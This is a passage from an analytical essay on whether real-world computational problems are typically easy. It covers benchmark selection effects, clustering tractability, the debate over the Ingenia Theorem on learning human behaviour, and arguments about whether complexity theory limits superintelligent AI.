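On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have existed as long as the cryptographic systems have. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, didn't affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers, and were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

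Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had called for the move to the newer standards to speed up immediately. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that eight large technology companies supported the call. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the research had not broken RSA-2048. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

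The announcement weakens the usual argument for conjectured hardness, which is that many capable people have tried to find a fast algorithm and failed. In at least some widely used systems, those people had missed something that AI models could help find. Nobody outside a small group knows how much the discoveries matter in practice. Finding a weakness that cut an attack from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹¹⁰ would be a major mathematical result, but the attack would still be infeasible.

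The findings also give little evidence about whether hard instances exist at all. Breaking one system removes one source of hard instances, and cryptographers can switch to another system based on different mathematics, as they are doing now. If any one-way function exists, some efficient source produces hard instances, and nothing announced so far rules that out.

### How common hard instances are

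The essay *Is computational hardness the rule or the exception?* (2015) raises the possibility that natural instances are easy and that cryptography is an outlier because people design its instances to be hard. Multipliers and the open problems in MIPLIB show that ordinary engineering and planning can also unintentionally produce instances that are hard for the best general solvers.

How common hard instances seem depends on which problems one counts. A browser and a website usually create a new cryptographic instance each time they set up a secure connection, which probably adds up to billions a day. By that count, hard instances are among the most common that people create, but hardly anyone needs to solve the cryptographic ones. Among the problems people want solved, those that no available method can solve seem to be a minority, though nobody has a representative sample.

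A small number of hard instances can still have large consequences, as they did in the spectrum auction. In cryptography, the privacy of messages and the safety of online payments depend on the instances staying unsolved. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the warnings in December, although there was no public evidence that the new findings could reveal the private key to anyone's wallet.

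## Selection effects behind the impression of easiness

The claim that real instances are typically easy is a claim about proportions, and the instances that researchers see may not be a fair sample of those that arise. At least four filters could make problems look easier than they are:

1. People pose problems they expect to solve. Anyone can write the search for a stranger's AES key as a SAT formula, but few people bother, because they expect the solver to fail.
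2. People reformulate or shrink a model until the solver finishes. Jeremy Kun's team at Google did this when it split its data-centre plans into pieces.
3. Benchmark sets drop instances that no solver handles. SMT-COMP's *benchmark selection* (2012) excluded every instance whose answer was unknown from a competition for SMT solvers, which extend SAT solving to formulas about numbers and other data.
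4. Failures go unreported. A company that tries a solver for a month and gives up has little reason to publish its formulas, just as extinct lineages leave few traces of the problems they failed to solve.

### How filtering changes the proportions

Suppose 1,000 problems arise, of which 300 are easy and 700 are hard. If the record includes 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, it contains 270 easy problems and 70 hard ones. About 79% of recorded problems are then easy, compared with 30% of all the problems that arose.

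Filtering multiplies the ratio of easy to hard problems by the ratio of their recording rates, which is 9 here. Mild filters can combine into a strong one. For example, two filters in a row that each let easy problems through at three times the rate of hard ones also give a factor of 9. But if only 30% of problems were easy to begin with, it would take a factor of 231 to produce a record in which 99% are easy.

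Filtering also can't create easy instances. Among random formulas with a million variables near the threshold ratio, almost none are easy for today's solvers, so discarding the hard ones would leave almost none that a solver handles as quickly as an industrial formula. The speed of solvers on industrial formulas therefore still needs an explanation, and structure remains the best candidate. Filtering mainly casts doubt on the claim that problems from nature and society are typically easy.

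### How competitions choose their instances

*Robust Benchmark Set Selection for Boolean Constraint Solvers*, by Hoos, Kaufmann and colleagues, reports that the organisers of the 2012 SAT Challenge ran five leading solvers on all the available formulas. They left out any formula that none of the five could solve within 45 minutes, three times the competition's limit, and any that all five solved within 90 seconds. Such formulas don't help to rank solvers, so both rules make sense for a competition. But a high success rate on the remaining formulas is weak evidence about formulas in general, because at least one solver had already solved each of them.

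Later rules were less strict about unsolved formulas. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers started with 1,260 new formulas and removed the 248 that the older solver MiniSat could solve within ten minutes. They then took up to seven formulas with a solution and up to seven without one from each contributor, and used formulas with unknown answers only to fill the remaining places. Even so, 130 of the final 400 had unknown answers. The winner solved 264 of the 400, but this success rate is not fairly comparable with those from 2012.

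Contributors also filter what they send. In 2026 the SAT Competition required each team to submit 20 new formulas, including at least ten that MiniSat could not solve in a minute but the team's own solver could solve within an hour. Size may become another filter. After some solvers ran out of memory on huge formulas and proofs in 2025, Codel and colleagues asked whether to limit benchmark size.

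Some organisers have counted the easy instances in their collections before selecting any. PB26's *Benchmarks selection* counted them for pseudo-Boolean problems, which allow constraints such as 3x + 2y + z ≥ 4 on variables that are 0 or 1. It classed an instance as easy if every solver in a small representative group, including some weaker ones, solved it within a minute. By this measure, 35.5% of 20,906 yes-or-no problems and 15.4% of 15,268 optimisation problems were easy. The Hardware Model Checking Competition, HWMCC (2025), removed 23% of one type of problem and 37% of another because every participating solver had finished them within ten seconds.

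These percentages are well below what "typically easy" suggests, but they aren't estimates of how often real problems are easy. Requiring every solver to succeed is a strict test, and people tend to send competitions their more challenging problems. Many of the instances also aren't practical problems. In a lecture for their course *Practical SAT Solving*, Iser and Schreiber (2026) asked whether the SAT Competition's benchmarks were "real" applications. They showed a collection of 5,355 formulas, with families that included Rubik's cubes and sliding puzzles as well as railway safety and software checking.

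Competition rules remove both unsolved instances, which makes solvers look better, and easy ones, which makes them look worse. The balance between these effects changes from year to year.

### Hooker's criticism

Hooker's *Testing Heuristics* (1995) describes how selection can happen unintentionally. New test problems usually appear in a paper that introduces an algorithm, and the paper would probably not have been published if the algorithm had done badly on most of them. Problems that existing algorithms can solve are therefore more likely to become benchmarks.

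The benchmarks then influence which algorithms researchers keep. A new method that is good at other kinds of problems will do poorly on the benchmarks, so its inventor may dismiss it. Over the years, the known problems and algorithms come to suit each other, which can look like evidence that real problems have structure algorithms can use.

This process can also make problems look harder than they are, because a discarded algorithm might have solved problems that the surviving ones can't. Interior-point methods, for example, are now a standard way of solving linear programs. Hooker mentions a suggestion by Irvin Lustig, Roy Marsten and David Shanno that researchers might have judged these methods too unpromising to pursue if they had arrived a couple of years later, after the simplex method had improved.

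Hooker doubted that anyone could recognise a representative set of problems, since many are company secrets and new ones keep appearing. He recommended controlled experiments instead, in which researchers generate sets of problems that differ in one characteristic and measure its effect. Li and colleagues later did something similar by varying the hierarchy of communities in SAT formulas. Such experiments can show what makes an instance easy, but they don't measure how many real instances have that feature.

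### Mapping the gaps

Kate Smith-Miles and colleagues developed instance-space analysis to find which kinds of instance a benchmark set lacks. They measure features of each instance, such as the density of a graph, and use them to place similar instances close together on a two-dimensional map. They mark the regions where each algorithm does well. They also estimate which parts of the map an instance could occupy, so they can find regions where instances could exist but the benchmark set has none.

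In 2015, Smith-Miles and Simon Bowly applied this method to graph colouring. They chose target points on the map and used an evolutionary algorithm to produce graphs near them, including in regions the existing benchmarks had missed. Researchers can then test whether an algorithm that performs well in the familiar regions also performs well outside them.

A gap on the map means that the benchmarks lack a possible kind of instance, but that kind may never arise in practice. The map also depends on the chosen features. If they measure only properties like size and density, a formula that hides an encryption key could be close to an easy one on the map.

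### Clustering as a defence of filtering

Some researchers argue that it is reasonable to ignore hard instances. *Clustering is difficult only when it does not matter* (Daniely, Linial and Saks, 2012) makes this argument for data without meaningful groups, and credits its title to a remark by Tali Tishby.

They call a clustering good if each cluster contains at least a share α of the points and each point's average distance to any other cluster is at least γ times its average distance to its own. They prove that, for any fixed α > 0 and γ > 1, an algorithm can find every such clustering in polynomial time. The algorithm takes a random sample of the points and tries every way of dividing the sample into groups. For each division, it assigns every other point to the group that is closest on average. One of the divisions agrees with the good clustering, and assigning the other points to its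 groups recovers nearly all of that clustering.

The sample size doesn't depend on the amount of data, so the algorithm counts as polynomial. But with α = 0.1 and γ = 2, the bounds in the proof require a sample of several hundred thousand points. The number of ways to divide that many points into ten groups has hundreds of thousands of digits. A much smaller sample may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

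Daniely and colleagues use a closely related condition for data with many small clusters. They require that points outside a cluster be on average at least γ times as far from it as its members are. Their algorithm is fast if γ is above 3, but they prove that the problem is NP-hard at γ = 2.5, so even quite distinct clusters can be hard to find in the worst case.

### Ben-David's test

Other researchers have proved that clustering is easy under various conditions. Ben-David (2015), in *Computational Feasibility of Clustering under Clusterability Assumptions*, asked whether real data are likely to meet these conditions. The table shows how far apart the algorithms known at the time needed clusters to be. In the table, k is the number of clusters, and the average radius is the average distance from a point to the centre of its cluster.

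| Condition on the data | Separation needed |
|---|---|
| Using one cluster fewer makes the fit much worse | The best fit with one cluster fewer must be at least 200 times as bad |
| All nearly optimal clusterings group the points in nearly the same way | For nearly every point, the next centre is further away than its own by at least 20 average radii |
| Merging any cluster into another makes the fit worse by a set factor | For most clusters, all outside points are at least about log k average radii from the centre |
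| Every point is closer to its own centre than to any other by a set factor | A factor of about 2.4 |

Suppose two clusters of equal size have centres a distance D apart, and let r² be the average squared distance from a point to its centre. Merging the clusters raises this average from r² to r² + D²/4, so the 200-fold increase in the first condition requires D to be about 28 times r. Evenly filled discs stop touching when D is about 2.8 times r, so the condition requires them to be about ten times that far apart. Ben-David puts the required separation at a factor of 200, but that figure seems to compare a squared distance with an ordinary one. Even the corrected figure is more than one could expect of most real data.

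The last condition is milder, but the range of factors between hard and trivial problems is narrow. Finding the best clustering can be NP-hard if the factor is just below 2. If it is above about 3.7, every point is closer to all the members of its own cluster than to any point outside it, and a simple method works.

The theory has improved since then. Roughgarden (2018), in *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis*, reports that several standard clustering problems are easy if the best clustering stays the same when each distance is multiplied by any factor between 1 and 2. For round clusters of equal size, this requires a gap of at least one radius between them, which some real data may well have. But a single stray point halfway between two clusters would violate the condition. Relaxed versions tolerate some stray points, though the version Ben-David examined required fewer stray points than there were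 points in the smallest cluster.

Nobody can easily check whether real data meet these conditions, because all of them refer to the best clustering, which is NP-hard to find. *An Aposteriorical Clusterability Criterion for k-Means++ and Simplicity of Clustering* (2017) offers a partial solution with a test for finished clusterings. If the gaps between clusters are large enough, the clustering is certain to be the best one. By the paper's own account, the required gaps are as impractical as those Ben-David criticised.

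Ben-David still believes that most data of practical interest have meaningful clusters that aren't too hard to find. A shorter paper, *Clustering is Easy When ... What?* (Ben-David, 2015), suggests that the theory may be about the wrong task. Someone looking for duplicate patient records, for example, wants groups of very similar records and doesn't fix the number of clusters in advance. If users are flexible about what they ask for, clustering may seem easy partly because they have replaced a hard problem with an easier one that serves them just as well.

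### When filtering is legitimate

Premise 4 of the structure argument is that agents need to solve only easy instances. If nobody wants the answers to the hard instances, as may be the case when clustering data that has no clusters, it is fair to leave them out when counting how many problems are easy. Agents also choose their problems, so solving an easier problem that achieves the same goal is a real success and not an artifact of which problems get recorded.

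But people also drop problems whose answers they want. A company placing ten warehouses wants good locations even if its customers are spread evenly across the country, so clustering can matter when the data contain no natural groups. Near-optimal locations may be good enough for the company, but in the spectrum auction, even a slightly weaker solver would have been expensive. Anyone who leaves such cases out has to count what the agent loses by settling for less. Someone else, such as an opponent, a regulator or a customer, may also choose the problem.

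### Data that would separate the explanations

A log of every query that a deployed solver received would help measure the effect of filtering, provided it included the queries that timed out or were cancelled by users. Such logs probably exist. Neha Rungta of Amazon Web Services reported in 2022 that the company's tools were making a billion SMT queries a day. But queries can reveal a customer's designs or security settings, so companies have good reason to keep them private.

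If structure explains most of the easiness, solvers should usually succeed on the first version of a model, before anyone has simplified it. If reformulation explains more of it, the logs should contain early versions that timed out and smaller ones that replaced them. Upgrading to a faster solver would provide another test. If users respond by enlarging their models, the share of queries that time out would fall at first and then rise back towards its old level.

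Even a complete log would miss the problems that people never tried to solve. To find those, researchers could ask planners and engineers to list the questions they want answered, before considering which are feasible, and then give every question to a solver. They would also need to record how valuable each answer would be, to separate the problems people abandoned as too hard from those they didn't care about.

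The simulations of the spectrum auction come fairly close to a complete log. Software generated the checks by following the auction's rules, so nobody could withhold a check that looked difficult, and Neil Newman and colleagues counted every timeout. Filtering of individual checks therefore probably doesn't explain their solver's very high success rate. However, the auction's format had already avoided a much harder problem.

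## Whether human behaviour is too hard to learn from data

The structure argument also settles a dispute about machine learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue, with a mathematical proof, that no feasible method can produce a human-like or human-level mind by learning from data. They wanted to rebut the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as versatile as a person, is inevitable and close. If they are right, any system people build in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy" that superficially resembles a mind.

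### The learning problem

In the proof, an imaginary engineer called Dr. Ingenia works under ideal conditions. The engineer can draw examples from a distribution D, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors. The engineer may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and a suitable program is certain to exist.

Situations and behaviours are strings of bits, and each situation has n bits. In any situation, some behaviours count as human-like. The task is to find a program of at most K bits whose probability of picking a human-like behaviour exceeds that of random guessing by at least 1/nᵈ, for some constant d. If a quarter of the behaviours are human-like in each situation, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. With n = 10,000 and d = 1, a program that succeeds 25.01% of the time is good enough. The learning method may also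 fail on most runs, as long as it finds such a program in, say, one run out of 10,000.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They argue that real engineers face a harder task, with messy data and higher standards, so if AI-by-Learning is intractable, building a human-like AI from human data must be too.

### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved to be intractable in 2022. The input is a number k and a source of examples, each consisting of an n-bit string and a label that is 0 or 1. One of two statements is true, and the task is to decide which:

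- Some fast program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly.
- No program of at most k bits, however slow, predicts the label with a probability above ½ + 2^(−nᶜ), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

With n = 10,000 and c = ½, the second statement means that no short program beats a coin toss by more than about 10⁻³⁰.

Telling these cases apart takes surprisingly few examples. Suppose k is 1,000 and someone draws 1,021 examples. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs. If none of them beats chance, each one fits all the examples with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰²¹, so the probability that any of them does is at most about one in a million. The examples are therefore almost certainly enough to tell the cases apart, but doing so requires finding out whether any of the programs fits them all. The obstacle is computing time rather than a shortage of data, although van Rooij and colleagues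 write that scaling up would also take an astronomical number of samples.

Now suppose that a fast learning method M solved AI-by-Learning. It would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, set K = k, and run M on the examples.
2. Test the program that M produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
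4. If that program clearly beats 50%, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that no short program beats chance.

If a perfect program exists, some of M's runs must produce a program that beats chance. If each run has a one in 10,000 chance of success, the probability that 100,000 runs all fail is about one in 22,000. If no short program beats chance, M can't produce one that does. So M would make Perfect-vs-Chance easy, and every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm. Theorists believe this is false, so they would conclude that M doesn't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

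### Guerzhoy's objection

M was supposed to learn human behaviour, but the examples it receives in step 1 may have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the problem, but the proof lets it be any samplable distribution, meaning any that an efficient process can draw from.

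If M only has to learn human behaviour, it may fail on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, so the reduction doesn't work. If M has to learn from every samplable distribution, the reduction works, but the theorem then shows only that no efficient method can learn every efficiently computable function, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s, under standard assumptions.

The proof uses no facts about people, so the same argument would work with "the labels of ImageNet photographs" in place of "human behaviour". It would then show that learning to classify those photographs is infeasible, yet neural networks learn to do it. Guerzhoy adds the simpler task of learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof would also apply to this task, which is certainly tractable.

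The objection also undermines the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data and low standards make Dr. Ingenia's problem easier than the real one, but having to handle every samplable distribution may make it much harder. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular formula intractable because SAT is NP-complete, when the formula might be a 2-SAT instance.

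One can take this objection further, because van Rooij and colleagues grant that human cognition is a form of computation. If one program of feasible size and speed generates human behaviour, a "learning method" that ignores the data and prints that program would solve AI-by-Learning for human behaviour. Nobody knows such a program, but if one exists, learning this single distribution can't be intractable in the theorem's sense. As with SAT formulas, a claim of intractability has to be about a family of cases, such as all the minds that evolution might have produced, and whether it is true depends on the family chosen.

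### What a repair would need

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is achievable, and allows that someone might find a better proof. That proof would first need a mathematical definition of "human-like", since nobody can reduce a precise problem to a vague one. Van Rooij has suggested that the existing proof's restriction to samplable distributions matters. But these distributions include sources that produce mostly gibberish, and sources whose "behaviour" is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that is infeasible to undo.

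A repaired proof would also have to show that hard distributions occur in human data. People can follow any algorithm, including a hash function, but Guerzhoy doubts that this is enough, because human working memory is small and people usually need pen and paper for long calculations. If their notes are in the data, learning may be much easier, as it is for networks that see the intermediate steps of a computation. If someone removes the notes, a hardness result may no longer be interesting. In an extreme case, a person encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message. No learner can predict the encrypted text without the key, but we learn little from this about whether people are predictable. Most of the algorithms people follow may also have been written down already, so the training data could include the code.

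Finally, a proof would have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small filters across a whole picture, which suits photographs. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no bias helps on average over all possible problems, but human behaviour is one particular problem. A proof that it is intractable would have to rule out every bias that researchers could feasibly find.

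### Who has to prove what

The best argument for van Rooij and colleagues' position is about the burden of proof. They argue that anyone who says the search for human-like AI is bound to succeed must show that a tractable search procedure exists and that they have it. Pointing out that human behaviour is structured isn't enough, since data from the "learning parity with noise" problem are structured too, and no known algorithm learns the pattern efficiently. Human behaviour may also be less restricted than photographs, because people can apply any belief to any new problem. A chess player, for example, can work out why an opponent left the room angry and later use the episode in a novel.

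*Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article from the same school, restates the theorem as a result about human cognition and predicts that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. It adds that existing formal models of abilities such as reasoning, planning and communication are either tractable but limited to narrow domains, or general but intractable. This is a serious point, because it means nobody has yet described the structure that makes these abilities feasible. But people do reason and plan, so if cognition is computation, some restriction missing from the general models must make it feasible.

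The burden-of-proof argument works against the claim that AGI is inevitable, which Guerzhoy agrees nobody has proved. It doesn't support the opposite claim, because van Rooij and colleagues say they have proved that human-like AI is intractable, so they have to support that claim themselves. Their standard is also too strict for practical predictions. If a SAT solver handled the last 50 versions of a circuit, an engineer can reasonably expect it to handle the next one, even without a theorem that explains why.

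Guerzhoy's objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. In a workshop paper from the same year, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit involved. Many turn out to be arguments that a model can't learn something from a feasible amount of data, even when they seem to be arguments that no computer could do it.

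### Where a suitable bias could come from

Children learn to behave like people from less than 20 years of examples. If cognition is computation, a child's brain runs a feasible learning algorithm with a suitable bias. Defenders of the theorem could reply that finding this algorithm is the intractable part, and that evolution found it.

Guerzhoy responds that physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing them is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP. A simpler conclusion is that producing such organisms was not intractable. However, their existence is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because only a planet where they evolved would have anyone to consider the question. Evolution also had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, which engineers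 can't match by brute force.

Van Rooij's school has directly studied how hard it is to find a suitable bias. In a 2020 paper, Patricia Rich, van Rooij and two colleagues concluded that no efficient process can fit a mental toolbox of simple heuristics to every possible environment.

Choosing a rule can be much harder than using it, as a heuristic called take-the-best shows. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person goes through a list of cues, such as whether a city is a capital or has a university, and decides by the first cue on which the cities differ. With 30 cues, this takes at most 30 comparisons. But the cues can be ordered in about 2.7 × 10³² ways, and some orders give far more correct answers than others. Michael Schmitt and Laura Martignon proved in 2006 that finding the order with the fewest errors is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose number of errors is guaranteed to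 be within any constant factor of the minimum.

These results are a fair objection to anyone who says that heuristics suit their environment without explaining how they came to do so. But they have the same gap as the Ingenia Theorem, because they cover every possible environment or table of cues. In practice, take-the-best ranks cues by how often each one is right when it distinguishes two cities. This ranking is quick to calculate and often works well, though it doesn't always give the best order. Such shortcuts may work in real environments, but researchers have to test this for each one.

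### What existing language models add

Writing is human behaviour, and language models predict it far better than chance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random guess matches the next token of a text 0.002% of the time. Gyges makes the same point in *Counting Arguments and AI* about phone autocorrect, which also beats chance without checking every possibility. Gyges was responding to an estimate by van Rooij and colleagues that a 15-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations. That number doesn't show that learning is hard, since proteins fold despite having a huge number of possible shapes. But Gyges is wrong to treat the count as the core of their proof, because the reduction doesn't use it.

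If human text were a hard case of AI-by-Learning, a feasible learner's advantage over chance would become negligible as situations get longer. Measurements show the opposite trend over the lengths tested. In Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments, uncertainty about the next token fell as the models saw more of the preceding text, though only up to a few tens of tokens. No finite experiment can refute a claim about length growing without limit. But van Rooij and colleagues also apply their theorem to existing systems, and their claim that these systems fail even its low standard and don't approximate human behaviour at all is false for text.

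Doing better than chance is still far from being human-like. Van Rooij and colleagues cite studies in which models that seemed human-like behaved differently from people under more careful tests, and these studies are evidence about those models. But they also argue that anyone who finds an AI very human-like can't have tested it critically enough. They use the theorem to dismiss favourable results in advance. Since the theorem doesn't apply to human behaviour in particular, researchers have to judge each test on its merits.

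The theorem also defines success as imitation, meaning that a program chooses what a person might do. An AI can be very capable without being human-like in this sense. For example, Green and colleagues used a coding agent to write specialised SAT solvers that were usually faster than the best general-purpose ones, and the solvers' speed did not depend on whether the agent worked as a human programmer would.

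## Whether complexity theory limits capable AI agents

The dispute over learning human behaviour doesn't settle how far complexity theory limits AI. A broader argument is that the problems that matter are hard for any mind, however intelligent, so superhuman AI would achieve only a little more than people do.

### The case for a strong limit

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, used this argument against the idea that AI could improve itself very rapidly. His main example is computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times as much computing power as it did in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard, because even the fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to the square of the system's size. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Naam at length and tries to refute him.

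Naam thought that designing a mind might be similar. Suppose the effort grows with the square of the new mind's intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could put in twice the team's effort, which is enough for a mind √2 ≈ 1.4 times as intelligent as the team. That is about 70% as intelligent as the AI, so successive designs would get worse.

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, applied the argument to jobs. Theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so he concluded that people who work on such problems "need never fear for lack of work".

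Keith Adams argues more generally, in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, that natural problems will limit any AI just as they limit people. Adams reasons that nobody can prove theorems about what a superintelligence could do, because "intelligence" has no technical definition. "Hardness" does have one, and results about it apply to every possible program, however clever its author. Adams adds that engineers could use hard problems to impose further limits on AI, as cryptographers use them to restrict what attackers can do.

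If complexity theory limits people as well as AIs, we can infer little from those limits about whether an AI could outdo people. An agent may also be able to reach its goal without solving the hard problem. Branwen points out that the US National Security Agency, according to the documents Edward Snowden leaked, has many ways to read encrypted messages without solving the mathematical problem that protects them. It can intercept computers in the mail to install bugs, steal keys, or tap the cables between data centres.

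### The argument in eight steps

Branwen fills in the gaps in Naam's and Myhrvold's reasoning as follows:

1. Most tasks an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or in similarly difficult classes.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the instances are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger instances than other agents.
4. Solving a slightly larger instance brings only a slightly greater reward.
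5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has only small consequences, all AIs together will too.
8. AI will therefore have only small long-term consequences.

Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks most of the premises are false. The essay disputes step 1 by arguing that proofs of hardness usually concern exact answers to every instance of a general problem. An agent can often settle for a good approximation or specialise in the instances it meets. It can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way, but its owner can paint lines or barcodes on the floor. Changing the problem goes further than the structure argument, because the agent or its owner creates the structure.

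Step 1 looks wrong as a claim about most tasks, though the open problems in MIPLIB support a weaker version of it. Branwen doesn't reply separately to step 2, but the exact solution of an 85,900-point travelling salesman problem shows that step 2 doesn't hold for every instance.

Branwen objects to step 3 because complexity classes ignore constant factors. Two agents that face the same exponential growth can still differ greatly in speed if one has better code, specialised chips or more computers. Naam's calculation also holds the effort fixed. Under the same square law, an AI that spent four times as much effort could design a mind twice as intelligent. An AI could also avoid getting worse by copying itself.

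Step 4 fails wherever small advantages decide who wins. Branwen mentions races won by a fraction of a second and shipping companies with profit margins of only a few percent. But how much a small advantage matters depends on the task. A perfect solution to the world travelling salesman problem would barely shorten the best known tour. In simulations of the US spectrum auction, however, using even a slightly weaker solver was very expensive.

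Branwen's objection to step 5 is that small advantages can also add up. In 2016, the ratings of the best chess program and of Magnus Carlsen at his peak implied that the program would score about 94% in single games and have about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match.

Step 7 in effect assumes that AI systems will be rare. Training a person to play world-class Go takes many years, but a program can be copied almost instantly. If copies of a human-level system ran on millions of computers, society would change a great deal even if no copy could solve a larger problem instance than a person can.

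These replies refute an argument that AI must have small effects, but they don't show that its effects will be large. Scott Aaronson makes a similar distinction in a passage that Branwen quotes. He writes that if P ≠ NP, the limit applies to human brains as well as computers. To defeat humanity, machines would only need better "imperfect heuristics" than the ones evolution gave us, not a way to solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. Even a proof that P = NP wouldn't guarantee that machines could defeat humanity.

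### Problems that are hard even to approximate

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, take a position between Adams's and Branwen's in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They accept that complexity theory limits even a superintelligence, but doubt that the known limits predict much about what one could do. Provably perfect chess would require searching a prohibitively large tree of possible games, yet a program can play extremely well with far less computation. Negative results would be useful in practice only if they covered problems that are hard to solve even approximately, and theorists know much less about those. For many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation is possible may be to find one and run it.

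In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the result makes it NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, a standard method, on a whole range of optimisation problems. One example is Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between the groups. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a method that always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even 88%.

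This is the kind of theorem Genewein and colleagues asked for, but it still concerns worst-case guarantees. Max-Cut is the same problem as finding the ground state of a spin glass with every coupling equal to 1 and no magnetic field. On related spin-glass problems, quantum annealers and ordinary computers have come within about 1% of the minimum. A theorem that limited agents in practice would have to show that good approximations are hard to find on the instances agents typically face. The overlap gap results come closer, but they cover random instances and only some kinds of algorithm.

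### What more computing power buys

How much an agent gains from extra computing power depends on how fast the cost grows with the size n of the instance:

| Cost of an instance of size n | Gain from a million times more computing power |
|---|---|
| n² | Instances 1,000 times as large |
| n³ | Instances 100 times as large |
| 1.01ⁿ | About 1,390 more variables |
| 2^(n/2) | About 40 more variables |
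| 2ⁿ | About 20 more variables |

The last two rows are realistic for some problems in the worst case. Computational Complexity reports that the best algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for the travelling salesman problem and 2^(n/2) for subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power used in the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. At that rate, computing power grows a millionfold in ten years, which adds about 20 cities to the largest worst-case tour an agent can solve.

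This supports step 3 for instances that really take 2ⁿ steps. But an agent can gain much more from a better algorithm or easier instances than from more computing power. With 10¹⁸ steps, it can handle about 60 variables if the problem takes 2ⁿ steps. A million times more computing power raises this to 80, while reducing the number of steps needed to 1.01ⁿ raises it to over 4,000 without any extra computing power. The better algorithm has to work at realistic sizes, though, and the ones that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis don't.

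Naam's argument works best for well-designed ciphers. If trying every key is the fastest attack, making the key 20 bits longer cancels out a millionfold increase in the attacker's computing power and adds very little work for the user. The user can choose instances on which extra computing power hardly helps, but most customers have no reason to do this, and problems in nature aren't chosen to be hard.

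### Plans with many parts

An ambitious plan may involve so many problems that at least one is hard, even if most instances are easy, and one hard problem can be enough to block the plan. This challenges premise 4 of the structure argument, that agents need to solve only easy instances. If a plan has 100 subproblems and each is easy with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that all are easy is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 subproblems, it falls to about one in 23,000.

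The agent can respond by changing the plan. Suppose each subproblem has one substitute that would work just as well and is independently easy with probability 0.99. The chance that both are hard is then 0.0001, so the chance of completing the plan rises to about 99% for 100 parts and is about 90% for 1,000 parts.

These figures assume that the difficulty of a subproblem is independent of the difficulty of its substitute. If every way of reaching a goal requires the same secret key, extra substitutes don't help. Correlation between subproblems in the same plan can help, because if the hard ones tend to occur together, more plans will have none. Nobody has measured how often real plans depend on a hard problem that has no substitute, and that frequency matters more for premise 4 than the proportion of instances that are easy.

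### Limits of information

An agent may also fail because it lacks information, which even unlimited computing power wouldn't fix. With unlimited computing power, an agent could factor a 2,048-bit RSA key, because the key determines its factors. But it still couldn't recover a message from the encrypted text alone if the message was encrypted with a one-time pad, because that text is equally compatible with every message of the same length.

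Limited information also makes chaotic systems hard to predict, because small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If the errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend a forecast by only about 20 days. A faster computer doesn't extend it once the simulation is more accurate than the measurements. Even systems with local interactions and simple laws can be chaotic.

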